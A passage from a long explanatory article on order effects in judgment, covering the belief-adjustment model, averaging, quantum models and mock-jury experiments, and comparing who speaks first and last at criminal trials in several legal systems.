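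The same difficulty arises with how people process evidence. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports an attempt to apply the model to a task in which participants inflated balloons at the risk of bursting them. The participants could have used either evaluation or estimation, and they may have switched between step-by-step and end-of-sequence processing. A researcher who already knows the result can therefore probably find a version of the model that fits it. A convincing prediction has to specify the encoding, the process and the number of items in advance.

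The model also has no term for elapsed time, so it cannot explain why a week's delay in Miller and Campbell's vaporizer trial produced recency when it fell between the two arguments and primacy when it fell between the second argument and the judgment.

### The evidence in the 1992 paper

Hogarth and Einhorn first sorted earlier studies by response mode, complexity and length. For short series of simple items, they found mostly primacy when people judged once at the end and mostly recency when people judged after every item. This helped to explain why studies that looked alike had disagreed. There was much less evidence for some other combinations, especially those with complex material.

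The model's fit with earlier studies is not a strong test, since Hogarth and Einhorn designed it to explain those results. Its predictions for combinations that few researchers had tried could more easily have failed. Hogarth and Einhorn tested some of these in five experiments, and the results supported the model.

The experiments supported the model's predictions about the direction of the effects. Johar, Jedidi and Jacoby point out in *A Varying-Parameter Averaging Model of On-Line Brand Evaluations* that Hogarth and Einhorn presented evidence in different orders and checked whether people's overall judgments differed in the way the model implied. Hogarth and Einhorn did not estimate the model's parameters, so their experiments do not establish that a typical listener has $\alpha = 0.5$, or that the gap between two evenly matched speakers should be 9 points rather than 2 or 20.

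Many later experiments tested the step-by-step prediction. For example, in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) found a recency effect when students judged whether an approaching aircraft was friendly.

### The averaging model

An older account came from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who proposed that a judgment is a weighted average of everything a person has learned, including a neutral first impression. Lopes writes this as

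$$\text{judgment} = w_0 s_0 + w_1 s_1 + \cdots + w_n s_n,$$

where the weights add up to 1. An order effect occurs when an item's weight depends on its position. If the first speech has a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.3, there is primacy, and if the weights are the other way round, there is recency. The averaging model can describe either result once a researcher has estimated the weights, but on its own it does not predict which to expect.

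Lopes suggested that people do not deliberately calculate an average. They move their current judgment part of the way towards each new item, and the result behaves like an average. That is the belief-adjustment model's estimation mode, and Johar and colleagues note that their own averaging equation closely resembles it. With a fixed weight $w$, two steps of estimation give

$$S_2 = (1-w)^2 S_0 + w(1-w)\,s_1 + w\,s_2.$$

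The three weights add up to 1, as Anderson's model requires. The second speech has weight $w$, while the first has only $w(1-w)$ because the second moves the listener away from it. Reversing their order produces a gap between the final beliefs of $w^2$ times the difference between the positions the speeches suggest. With $w = 0.4$ and positions of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.16 × 0.6, or about +0.10.

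The same positions and the same 40 percent adjustment gave a gap of −0.12 when the first speech served as the anchor. This listener differs only in starting with an opinion and adjusting it twice. In estimation, then, which speaker benefits can depend on whether the judge already has a view of the question, though having one does not affect the gap in the evaluation proof above.

Evaluation and averaging predict different effects of uninformative evidence. Suppose a juror is fairly sure of guilt after the prosecution's speech, and the defence then reads out facts with no bearing on the case. In evaluation, this speech has a strength of 0 and the juror's belief does not change, whereas in averaging, the neutral speech pulls the judgment towards neutral, which helps the defence. Lopes cites experiments by Shanteau (1975) and by Troutman and Shanteau (1977) in which uninformative evidence moved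 people towards neutral. This supports averaging, or the estimation mode, over evaluation, at least for the kind of task used in those experiments.

Johar and colleagues estimated the weights from data. People chose which facts about a new brand to look at, and in what order, while rating the brand continuously. Facts seen later had more weight, though the effect was smaller among people who knew the product category well. Because people chose the order themselves, this is weaker evidence about order than if it had been assigned at random.

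### Attention decrement

Anderson and others explained primacy by *attention decrement*, meaning that people pay less attention to later items and so give them less weight. The classic case is a list of adjectives describing a stranger. A reader may form an impression from the first few words and skim the rest.

This would explain why the response mode matters. *Number averaging behavior* draws on research into such impressions to argue that primacy should generally be expected only when people give a single final response, and that other response requirements lead to recency or no effect. Someone who must give an opinion after each item has to keep paying attention, and Johar and colleagues cite this forced attention as the usual explanation for recency in step-by-step judgments. But equal attention to every item should produce equal weights, and so no order effect. Explaining recency requires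 a further assumption, such as the contrast effect or repeated averaging.

The two ideas can be combined, as Hogarth and Einhorn did for long series by letting sensitivity fall. Suppose that whichever speech comes second has only a share $r$ of the effect it would have had with full attention. For two equally strong speeches, with $a = b$, the gap becomes

$$r a^2 - (1-r)\,a.$$

The first term is the recency due to contrast, and the second is the primacy due to lost attention. They cancel when $r = 1/(1+a)$. With $a = 0.3$, as in the worked example, this happens at $r = 0.77$, so a judge whose attention falls by more than about 23 percent for the second speech will favour the first speaker instead of the second.

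The attention-decrement account and the belief-adjustment model differ most sharply when a judge hears two short but difficult speeches and then gives a single verdict. If attention decrement is the main influence, a tiring first speech should leave the judge less attentive to the second, so the first speaker should gain. In the belief-adjustment model, the last speaker should gain, because the difficulty makes the judge revise their opinion as they go. A study could separate the two accounts by making people attend to the second speech without asking for their opinion, for instance by telling them they will have to summarise it. That should remove any primacy due to inattention but leave the contrast effect in place.

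## Have the model's predictions held up in experiments?

The model predicts judgments reasonably well when people give one after each argument, but much less reliably when they wait until the end. Experiments have largely confirmed its prediction that people who read a few conflicting items and judge after each one favour the side that comes last. Its prediction of recency when people judge complex material only at the end has held up less well, and two well-known experiments found primacy where the model implies recency.

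### Recency with mixed evidence

Tubbs and colleagues tested Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 model in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993). In some experiments, each person saw the evidence in one order, and in others, each person saw both orders. When one item supported a claim and the other opposed it, the later item had more influence. This effect persisted after training that explained the task and helped people assess the evidence, so confusion about the instructions probably didn't cause it.

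One result from Tubbs and colleagues conflicts with the model's prediction that, in evaluation, two items supporting the same side produce the same final belief in either order. They found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the items were in value, whether or not they were on the same side. A strong argument followed by a weak one would then convince a listener less than the same two in reverse order. The model's estimation mode predicts this, because the size of its recency effect depends only on the distance between the positions that the items suggest. Perhaps people averaged the items even though the task called for evaluation.

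Also in 1993, Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick tested the model on air defence personnel. The effect of order depended on the response mode, as the model predicts. This support was useful because the participants had relevant experience, whereas most other tests had used students.

Accounting researchers have also used the model, because auditors weigh good and bad news about a company as it arrives. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed studies of auditing, tax and financial accounting and found mixed results. Most of the studies examined one variable at a time and ignored interactions between variables. This is a serious gap because the model makes predictions about combinations of response mode, complexity and length. For example, if auditors in an experiment always judge after every item and show recency, the experiment can't establish whether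 the recency would disappear if they judged only once, after seeing all the items.

### Late information that people can explain away

A 1996 study found primacy among officers who operate the Patriot anti-aircraft missile system. The officers worked in a simulator, which is closer to their real job than a paper questionnaire. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman attributes such results to how experienced people reinterpret information, with primacy occurring when they can explain away the latest item and recency when they can't.

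Suppose an aircraft gives the correct identification signal and then leaves the corridor reserved for friendly traffic. An officer who already thinks it is friendly may keep that opinion by assuming that the pilot is avoiding bad weather. If the aircraft leaves the corridor first, the officer may think it is hostile and dismiss the later signal as a trick.

The belief-adjustment equation has a term for how strong an item seems to the listener, so it could describe these officers by giving the late item a strength near zero. But the model has no rule for when this will happen, so a researcher would have to know in advance which items the officers could explain away. In a debate, the opening speaker might supply the explanation, for instance by warning that the other side will cite a discredited study.

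### The same case judged in two ways

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared response modes directly. They wrote a short criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two baby sons were quashed on appeal in 2003. The prosecution and the defence each had four pieces of evidence, and the researchers varied which side came first.

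In Study 1, 81 people rated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict after every piece of evidence. Another 78 did so only after each complete side. Qiao and Lagnado call the second group end-of-sequence, although its members also gave a judgment halfway through. They needed the halfway rating to calculate what each person should believe after hearing the other side.

In Study 2, participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece, then read all of the second side's evidence before judging again. If people favour the last side only when they judge its evidence piece by piece, the recency effect should disappear.

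| When people judged | Participants | Guilt rating, prosecution first | Guilt rating, prosecution last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: after every piece | 81 | 0.48 | 0.67 | +19 points |
| Study 1: after each side | 78 | 0.50 | About 0.55 | About +5 points, not significant |
| Study 2: after every piece of the first side, then once | 93 | 0.55 | 0.61 | +5 points, not significant |

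(The "about" figures are estimates from the published test statistics.)

Order also affected the verdicts of people who judged after every piece, but had no significant effect on verdicts in the other two rows.

These results contradict Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that complex material produces recency in either response mode. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that their case may not have been complex enough to make people revise their opinion as they went. But the model predicts primacy when people judge simple material once, and the results showed no sign of primacy either. The results also conflict with the model if each side counts as a single item, because people who judged after each side would then have been working step by step, and the contrast effect should have favoured whichever side came last. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people may instead have built one story out of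 all the evidence.

The null results are less decisive than they look. Both gaps lean towards recency, and each has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be anything from slight primacy to recency of about 15 points. In Study 1, the gap was about 14 points larger for people who judged after every piece than for those who judged after each side, but by a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Qiao and Lagnado report a significant interaction between order, response mode and stage, but it also reflects the ratings people gave halfway through, when they had heard only one side.

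The researchers also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's next guilt rating should be, given these answers and the previous rating. People who judged after every piece stayed close to the calculated values throughout, yet still showed a 19-point order gap. This is possible because Bayes' rule removes order effects only when a piece of evidence has the same strength wherever it comes. These people may have judged the same evidence to be stronger when it came later, or small errors may have added up over seven updates.

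In Study 2, the calculation from people's own assessments of the evidence predicted final guilt ratings of 0.70 with the prosecution first and 0.49 with it last, a primacy effect of 21 points. The actual ratings were 0.55 and 0.61. People therefore moved further towards the second side than their assessments justified, although the difference was statistically significant only when the defence came second. Perhaps two biases cancelled out, one in how people assessed the evidence and one in how they used it. Or the assessments may have been poor, since it is hard to judge how likely four pieces of evidence are together.

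### Asking for a rating halfway

Wojciechowski and colleagues also varied whether people gave a rating halfway through. Their 120 lawyers, judges and lay people each rated three criminal cases only at the end, and another three after each half. The recency effect was larger when people had rated the first half. This fits the model's distinction between response modes and resembles the homeopathy experiments, where recency appeared only among readers who gave a rating between the texts. It is harder to reconcile with Qiao and Lagnado's Study 1, where people who judged after each side showed no clear recency.

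Halfway judgments may have contributed to the recency effect in the study of physicians who estimated the chance of an infection. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham re-examined that task in 2018 and found no order effect. This may be because they changed how the information was presented, but they also noted that the original researchers had asked for an initial judgment that could have served as an anchor.

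Asking people for more judgments doesn't always make them more responsive to new evidence. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that the more often people had to say whether a suspect was guilty, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. The belief-adjustment model has no term for this effect. Its equations predict the same response to the next item whether a person reports a belief or forms it privately.

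### A large effect in a minority of people

In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) studied order effects using colored cards, so participants had no arguments to interpret. A wheel selected one of two ten-card decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants saw four cards drawn from the selected deck, each returned before the next draw. After every card, they gave the probability that the deck was the mostly blue one. The earlier cards stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect.

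In the version where six of the ten cards had the majority colour, people who saw one card of each colour gave the blue deck 8.2 points more when the blue card came last. After two blue cards and one orange, people gave the blue deck about 9 points less when the orange card came last than when it came earlier. The belief-adjustment model can match both results if each card closes 30 percent of the distance to certainty, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 points.

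With the same numbers, though, the model also predicts that the final judgment depends on whether the orange card comes first or second. It predicts a 9-point gap between those orders after two cards. The third card, which is blue in both, closes 30 percent of the remaining distance and so should reduce the gap to about 6 points. The actual gap was only 0.2 points. In the model, recency fades gradually as more evidence arrives, but here a single blue card removed it.

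Participants also differed widely, which the average does not show. Of the 47 participants in this version, 33 showed no order effect after three blue cards and one orange. The other 14 rated the blue deck 38 points lower when the orange card came last, and often thought the orange deck more likely even though three of the four cards were blue. In a version with more informative cards, 11 of 48 participants overreacted in this way.

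In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, people can differ in how sensitive they are to evidence, but an average sensitivity would describe almost nobody in this experiment. If jurors were like these participants, an average gap of 10 points could mean that order does not affect most of them but makes a few change sides. The share of such people may be higher in the general population, because Sarnoff excluded about a fifth of participants for making too many mistakes.

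### Confidence and practice

One explanation for recency is that people overreact to new evidence when they are unsure of what they already believe. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000), 140 students played a naval officer deciding whether an aircraft was friendly. They learned whether it was on a commercial route and whether it answered a warning, and rated their belief after each fact. Before any training, they put the chance that it was friendly at 50.8 out of 100 when the favourable fact came last and 41.9 when it came first, a recency effect of about 9 points.

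The students then practised in blocks of 36 trials, in which they could find out what each aircraft really was. The recency effect remained after the first block but had disappeared by the third. Wang and colleagues argue that practice made the students more confident, and so less inclined to overreact. The belief-adjustment model can describe this as a fall in sensitivity. Halving a person's sensitivity to both kinds of evidence would cut the gap to a quarter, because the gap is the product of the two sides' effects. Unlike the confidence account, though, the model doesn't predict that practice should lower sensitivity.

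*Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments* (Morton, 1993) added confidence to the belief-adjustment model. In this version, confident people tend to keep their early beliefs, which favours primacy, while people with little confidence show the contrast effect, which favours recency. Morton tested the predictions on 50 auditing students and 85 experienced auditors, who read about the strengths and weaknesses of a company's safeguards against accounting errors. The predictions held for the students but not for the auditors, who showed either recency or no order effect.

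Practice reduced recency effects in Wang's students, but experience on the job did not do the same for the auditors, possibly in part because the students could check each answer immediately, while an auditor may not learn of a mistake for years, if ever. Jurors and debate judges also rarely find out whether they were right, so experience alone probably won't eliminate the effect in them either.

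### Early opinions that change how people read later evidence

*Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) provides the strongest challenge to the step-by-step prediction. In the experiment, 118 students imagined spending a $150 birthday gift on a handheld electronic organiser. They read about six features, one at a time: one attractive (the software), one unattractive (a price of about $199) and four roughly neutral. Half the students saw the software first and the price fifth, and the others saw the price first and the software fifth.

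After each feature, the students rated it, said whether buying or not buying was ahead, and bet on which would win. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency for a short series like this one, with a judgment after every item. The students instead showed a large primacy effect. When the attractive feature came first, 48 percent chose to buy, compared with 22 percent when it came fifth, an order gap of −26 points.

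The ratings suggest that students interpreted new information to agree with a leaning they had already formed, which Bond and colleagues call *information distortion*. Students rated the same four neutral features at 6.06 out of 9 on average if they had started with the software, and 4.86 if they had started with the price. They also found the price less off-putting when they already liked the product. Unlike the contrast effect, which makes a strong early opinion easier to weaken, distortion protects it.

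In a second experiment, students assessed scholarship applicants and formed their own first impressions. Those who began with a good impression of an applicant gave higher ratings to the qualities they judged later. This is weaker evidence because a generous student would tend to give high marks both first and last. The organiser experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled which feature came first.

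Distortion can explain why the Patriot officers favoured early information, which the contrast effect can't. It is less able to explain the recency in Qiao and Lagnado's Study 1 or in the experiments by Tubbs and colleagues. The results may differ because some later material is more open to interpretation. Four of the five later features of the organiser were neutral, so a reader could take them either way, but a defence speech is written to be hard to read as support for the prosecution. Bond and colleagues also asked students to name a leader after every feature, which may have strengthened their early leanings. A judge who has to announce who is ahead after each speech might be affected in the same way.

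### A quantum model of belief

Trueblood and Busemeyer's quantum probability model (2011) uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe beliefs, without assuming anything about the physics of the brain. In ordinary probability, a person can consider two facts together, and their order doesn't matter. But the quantum model treats some facts as requiring different points of view that a person can't adopt at the same time. Considering one of these facts changes the state of mind in which the person considers the other.

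This model represents a belief as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer to a question as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. Once the person has given an answer, the arrow points in that answer's direction. Suppose the arrow starts at 0 degrees, "yes" to question A lies at 45 degrees, and "yes" to question B lies at 90 degrees. If A comes first, the probability of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If B comes first, the probability is 0, because an arrow at 0 degrees has no projection onto a direction at 90 degrees. The full model applies the same idea to evidence, so a juror who turns to the defence's point of view starts from wherever the prosecution left the arrow.

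In *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, Trueblood and Busemeyer summarise a test with 291 people who read invented criminal cases. They judged guilt before any evidence and again after each side, and the researchers varied both the order and the strength of the cases. The quantum model fitted the results better than two earlier models with the same number of adjustable parameters, the adding and averaging versions of the belief-adjustment model (which correspond to evaluation and estimation). The adding version also fitted well, but less so when the evidence was extreme. Since everyone gave a rating after each side, the comparison provides little evidence about people who give only a final verdict.

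The quantum model also offers a reason why a halfway rating should matter. Giving a rating moves the arrow, so the second side's evidence acts on a different belief than it would have without the rating. Wojciechowski and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the larger recency effect among people who rated the first half. But the prediction doesn't distinguish between the theories very well. *The cost of asking* reports four experiments with 868 people answering workplace surveys, in which rating one item biased the rating of the next. Both the quantum model and the belief-adjustment model could broadly reproduce the results.

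A Bayesian model can also produce order effects. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) models people as treating each question as a small experiment on their own beliefs. If they think two questions are related, reflecting on one changes their answer to the other. This model needs fewer parameters than the quantum one, and their predictions can differ. Unlike the Bayesian model, the quantum model requires the chance of giving the same answer to both questions to be equal in either order (0.5 in the example above). Researchers can test this equality with a survey that asks the questions in both orders, but not with a debate that ends in a single verdict.

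### When a weak reply helps the other side

All versions of the belief-adjustment model discussed so far have trouble explaining a finding by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), whose mock jurors gave the guilt ratings of 0.72 and 0.75. People who had heard a strong case for one side could become more confident in it after hearing a weak case for the other. In evaluation, these versions predict that even a feeble defence speech can only lower the belief in guilt, as long as it counts in the defendant's favour at all.

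The equation could account for the finding if its reference point were something other than zero or the current belief. Suppose a juror compares the defence with what they would expect from a decent one. If they expect evidence of strength −0.4 and hear only −0.1, the difference is +0.3, and their belief in guilt rises. A juror who hears a single circumstantial witness and wonders why the prosecutor had nothing better is reasoning in much the same way.

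## Who speaks first and last at a trial, and does it change verdicts?

The prosecution normally opens a criminal trial, but legal systems differ on who speaks last. In US federal courts the prosecution does, while in England and Germany the defence does. Mock jurors have usually favoured the side whose evidence came last, though a few experiments found the opposite. No court appears to have varied the speaking order at random, so the effect on real verdicts is unknown.

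### Who has the last word

Under Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the government argues first, the defence argues next, and the government then rebuts (*Rule 29.1. Closing Argument*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2015). A prosecutor who gives up the first speech can't save everything for the rebuttal. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Smith* (2020), a trial judge allowed this. The appeal court called it an error because it made it harder for the defendant to answer the government's arguments, but still upheld the conviction.

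For England and Wales, *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* set out the steps of a trial in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases:

1. The prosecutor may outline the case.
2. The judge may invite the defendant to say briefly what is in dispute.
3. The prosecutor presents evidence.
4. The defence may outline its own case if it plans to call a witness to the facts other than the defendant.
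5. The defendant may testify, call witnesses and introduce other evidence.
6. Either side may add further evidence if the law allows it, for example to rebut something the other side introduced.
7. The prosecutor may make a closing speech if the defendant has a lawyer or has called another witness to the facts, or if the judge permits it.
8. The defendant may make a closing speech.

(The *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* have since replaced these rules, consolidating them with nine sets of amendments.)

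In England, the defence now has the last word, but before 1964 the prosecution could reply after the defence's final speech if the defence had called a witness to the facts other than the accused. In a parliamentary debate on changing this rule, Viscount Colville said that defence lawyers had to choose between calling a useful witness and speaking last (Hansard, 1964). Supporters of the change also thought that procedure should favour the defence where possible, and that the last word would do so "marginally". Scotland and Jersey already let the defence speak last.

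Opponents replied that nobody had complained about the old rule, and that it gave lawyers an excuse not to call an unsuitable witness whom a client insisted on. They also argued that jurors in a long case might learn more from an impartial summary by the prosecution than from a one-sided appeal by the defence. Parliament passed the *Criminal Procedure (Right of Reply) Act 1964*, which puts the prosecution's speech before the defence's.

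Canada has a rule much like the one England gave up. According to vLex's summary of *R. v. Rose* (1998), the prosecution addresses the jury last if the accused has called a witness. A defendant argued that this forced the accused to choose between calling witnesses and fully answering the case against them, but the Supreme Court of Canada found no procedural unfairness.

Germany, which is outside the common-law tradition, goes furthest in protecting the defence's last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) explain in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that the code of criminal procedure guarantees it to the defendant, and that the courts have extended the right to defence lawyers. If the prosecution responds to the defence lawyer's closing speech, the lawyer may speak again, and the prosecution may not answer. The defence can then go back over all the evidence or even introduce more.

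### Why the prosecution opens

The usual reason is the burden of proof. The prosecution has to prove guilt, so the defendant has nothing to answer until the prosecution has presented its case. Spottswood (2015) writes in *Ordering Proof* that American courts give the first and last word to the side with the burden of persuasion. In civil trials, that side is normally the plaintiff.

The committee that drafted Rule 29.1 gave a different reason. It thought defendants should know the arguments the prosecution has actually made before deciding whether and how to reply. This is a good reason for the prosecution to go first, but it doesn't explain why the prosecution should also go last. If the prosecution makes a new point in rebuttal, the defendant cannot reply to it.

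Going second has advantages that don't depend on how jurors weigh early and late evidence. For example, a defendant with previous convictions may not want to testify, because the prosecutor could then bring up those convictions. Going second lets the defendant see how damaging the prosecution's evidence is before deciding. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call the same witnesses. In the model, a party sometimes prefers to present evidence second but never prefers to present it first.

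Sentencing may be an exception. Spottswood cites Birte Englich and colleagues (2005), who suggested that the defence would do better to speak first when lawyers recommend a sentence. If a prosecutor has asked for five years, a defence lawyer may feel that three is the lowest credible request, but might have proposed one year if speaking first.

### Experiments that swapped the two sides

In 1968 the legal scholar Lawson reviewed the research on persuasion and predicted, with a "reasonably high degree of confidence", that the side jurors hear first influences them more. Most later experiments that switched the order of the prosecution's and defence's evidence found a recency effect instead.

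In 1959 Norman Anderson, who developed the averaging model of judgment, presented prosecution and defence evidence in different orders and asked for judgments at several points. Qiao and Lagnado report that Anderson found a recency effect and that Furnham replicated it in 1986. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency most reliably when people make repeated judgments, so Anderson's result may not apply to jurors who vote once.

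A 1998 experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson suggests that the timing of judgments affects recency. Participants showed recency whenever they judged guilt after each piece of evidence. When they judged only at the end, they showed it only if they had also received background information about the case.

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) tested whether the result depended on how each side arranged its own evidence. They varied which side went first and whether the evidence ran from weak to strong or strong to weak. They found a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. Thibaut and Walker later argued that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials.

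But Stone had found clear primacy in 1969. Stone's mock jurors read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, then did the same for the other side. Finally, they heard a forceful closing speech for the prosecution. The primacy effect is hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model, since the jurors gave a judgment after each side. Perhaps writing down even a tentative verdict made them reluctant to change it.

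Insko's 1962 mock trial produced both primacy and recency effects. Some statements presented only one side's evidence, while fuller ones also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. Recency occurred when a one-sided statement came first and a fuller one second. Primacy occurred when the order was reversed and participants knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. The fuller statement was more persuasive in both cases, so the results may show the benefit of answering the other side more than the benefit of speaking first or last.

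Engel and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They invented a case in which a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. The thief used the regular access code, which few people knew, and a confident eyewitness placed Hans at the scene. But someone else saw Hans soon afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach so quickly. Participants read each piece of evidence on a screen and couldn't go back to it. They also received a standard American instruction on proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

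The first study had 221 participants. Some read all the incriminating evidence before the evidence in Hans's favour, while others read the two kinds mixed together. Temple Law School quotes conviction rates of 32 percent and 40 percent from the version published in 2020, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Ratings of the probability of guilt differed more clearly and were lower when the evidence in Hans's favour came last.

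In the second study, with 332 participants, a third group read the evidence in Hans's favour first, which makes it possible to calculate the order gap. Halfway through, about half of the participants also said which verdict they were leaning towards.

| Final judgment | Asked for a leaning halfway | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdicts | No | 28% | 55% | +27 points |
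| Guilty verdicts | Yes | 33% | 58% | +25 points |
| Average rated probability of guilt | No | 54% | 69% | +15 points |
| Average rated probability of guilt | Yes | 53% | 64% | +11 points |

(The figures come from the study's regression estimates.)

The gap in verdicts is much larger than the gap in rated probability, perhaps because many people were close to the level of certainty at which they would convict.

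People also changed their minds a lot between the halfway point and the end. Among those who read the incriminating evidence first, about 60 percent leaned towards conviction halfway through, but only 33 percent convicted. Among those who read the evidence in Hans's favour first, 12 percent leaned towards conviction halfway through, but 58 percent convicted.

In the study by Engel and colleagues, stating a leaning made no significant difference to the order effect. In the experiments by Wojciechowski and colleagues and in the homeopathy experiments, the recency effect was stronger when people gave a rating halfway through. The results may differ because Engel and colleagues told people that the leaning was not binding, which may have made it easier to abandon.

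The participants did reinterpret the evidence. They rated how convincing similar facts were before they knew about the case, then rated the evidence itself after their verdict. The second ratings had moved towards the verdict by about 5 percent of the scale. This shift resembles the information distortion that produced primacy among the students choosing an electronic organiser, but it was about equally strong in every order and did not preserve people's early opinions.

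### Experiments that moved a witness or a single fact

The best-known primacy result comes from Donald Pennington's *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), which tested Thibaut and Walker's claim. Pennington thought that earlier simulations had not followed courtroom procedure closely enough, so he kept the structure of a criminal trial while changing the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Mock jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the most incriminating witnesses came first and gave their most incriminating testimony first.

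Walker and colleagues changed which side went first, while Pennington changed the order of witnesses within a trial, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. Both could be right, in which case a side would do best to speak last and to call its strongest witness at the start of its own case.

Costabile and Klein (2005) found that mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the last witness gave a critical piece of incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. How well the jurors remembered the evidence partly explained the difference.

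Other experiments with individual items of evidence have mostly found recency too. Charman and colleagues (2016) found it with DNA evidence and an alibi, even though people gave their judgment only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado list similar results for eyewitness testimony and for forensic evidence such as hair, shoe prints and CCTV footage.

Information that excuses an offender may reduce punishment more when people hear it early. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), in *Law and Order*, asked 132 Americans to choose punishments for the offenders in six short stories. In one, someone tripped a stranger who kept jumping the queue at a café. Some participants read that the offenders had difficult backgrounds, such as poverty or bullying, and others read about ordinary ones. A difficult background reduced the punishment only when participants read about it before reading about the offence. A second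 study with 316 people found the same pattern for planned and impulsive offences.

Conder and colleagues suggest that people who hear about the offence first quickly form a bad opinion of the offender's character. Courts usually hear about the offence before they hear about a difficult background, the order that made the background ineffective in these studies. However, the participants read undisputed facts rather than opposing lawyers' arguments, and they decided how much to punish someone, not whether the person was guilty.

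In a 1990 experiment, Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence, with a lawyer's explanation either before or after it. The explanation had more influence when it came before the evidence for people who enjoy thinking, and when it came after for people who do not. This fits Haugtvedt and Wegener's account, in which more thought favours whichever message comes first.

Differences in what the researchers reordered explain only some of the conflicting results. They can explain why Pennington's result differs from that of Walker and colleagues. But Stone swapped whole cases, as Walker and colleagues did, and found primacy. Conder and colleagues moved a single item, as Costabile and Klein did, but found the opposite effect. Of these experiments, only Pennington's tested witness order, so it is unclear whether reordering witnesses generally produces primacy.

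How jurors can use an item may matter more than its size. A difficult childhood or a lawyer's explanation gives people a way to interpret other facts, so it may need to come before they settle on one. A DNA match mainly helps them decide whether the defendant did it, which it can do at any point. This would explain why Conder and Costabile got different results, but to test it, an experiment would have to move both kinds of item within the same case.

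Recency is the more common finding. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) lists eight studies or reports that found recency, one that found primacy (Pennington's), and one that found both. The count isn't weighted by the size or quality of the experiments, and it leaves out Stone's, so it is weak evidence about how often a real jury would show recency.

### What mock trials leave out

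The experiment by Engel and colleagues took about 45 minutes, including the questionnaires, and the ones by Qiao and Lagnado took nine minutes, whereas a real trial can last for weeks. By the time the defence finishes, jurors may have forgotten much of what the prosecution's first witnesses told them. Miller and Campbell found recency in a similar situation, when people heard the two cases a week apart and gave their judgment immediately after the second. But closing speeches remind jurors of evidence from both sides, which should reduce the effect of forgetting.

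Spottswood expects primacy in American trials, partly because the judge's instructions create a pause between the evidence and the decision. The pause might weaken recency, but it is usually much shorter than the week that Miller and Campbell needed to produce primacy. Spottswood also argues that jurors interpret later evidence in light of the first explanation they accept. The stolen-money study is evidence against this, because people changed their minds even after saying which way they were leaning.

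Most mock trials also leave out live cross-examination. In a real trial, the defence can question each prosecution witness immediately, so jurors don't hear the whole prosecution case before any challenge to it. The group that read mixed evidence about Hans may be a better comparison for a real trial. Its conviction rate was about 10 percentage points higher than when the incriminating evidence came first, and almost 15 points lower than when it came last. Swapping the order of the sides may therefore have less effect when both sides question the witnesses.

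The participants in these experiments usually decide alone, but real jurors deliberate, which could make an order effect larger. Suppose that moving the prosecution from first to last raises each juror's chance of initially favouring conviction from 45 to 55 percent, and that the twelve jurors form their views independently. The chance that at least seven of them favour conviction then rises from 26 to 53 percent. If juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority, a 10-point gap among individuals becomes a 27-point gap among juries.

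Deliberation could also make the effect smaller. One juror may remember an early witness whom the others have forgotten, and discussing that testimony may give it new weight. Experiments on people who decide alone cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

Judges' instructions might also help. Temple Law School notes that Lawson found a study in which a warning about first impressions reduced primacy. A similar warning about the last speech might reduce recency. But in the 1964 debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Chorley doubted that a judge's careful summing-up could undo the effect of a "fighting speech" by the prosecution, because emotion often influences jurors more than dispassionate words.

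Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer. The higher stakes of a real trial might lead jurors to guard against order effects, but Spottswood doubts that this happens with primacy in most trials. Trials can also make people feel sympathy for a victim or anger about a crime, and Engel and colleagues think order might matter more when emotions are strong.

### Professional judges and real courts

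Legal experience does not seem to remove the effect. The Polish judges whom Wojciechowski and colleagues tested also showed recency.

Judges in some European countries may read the prosecutor's file before the trial. Spottswood worries that they will then look for evidence that confirms the prosecutor's account. In a study Schünemann reported in 1983, judges who had read the file before the hearing convicted more often than those who had not. This could be a primacy effect, but the judges who read the file also saw the prosecution's material an extra time, so order alone may not explain the difference.

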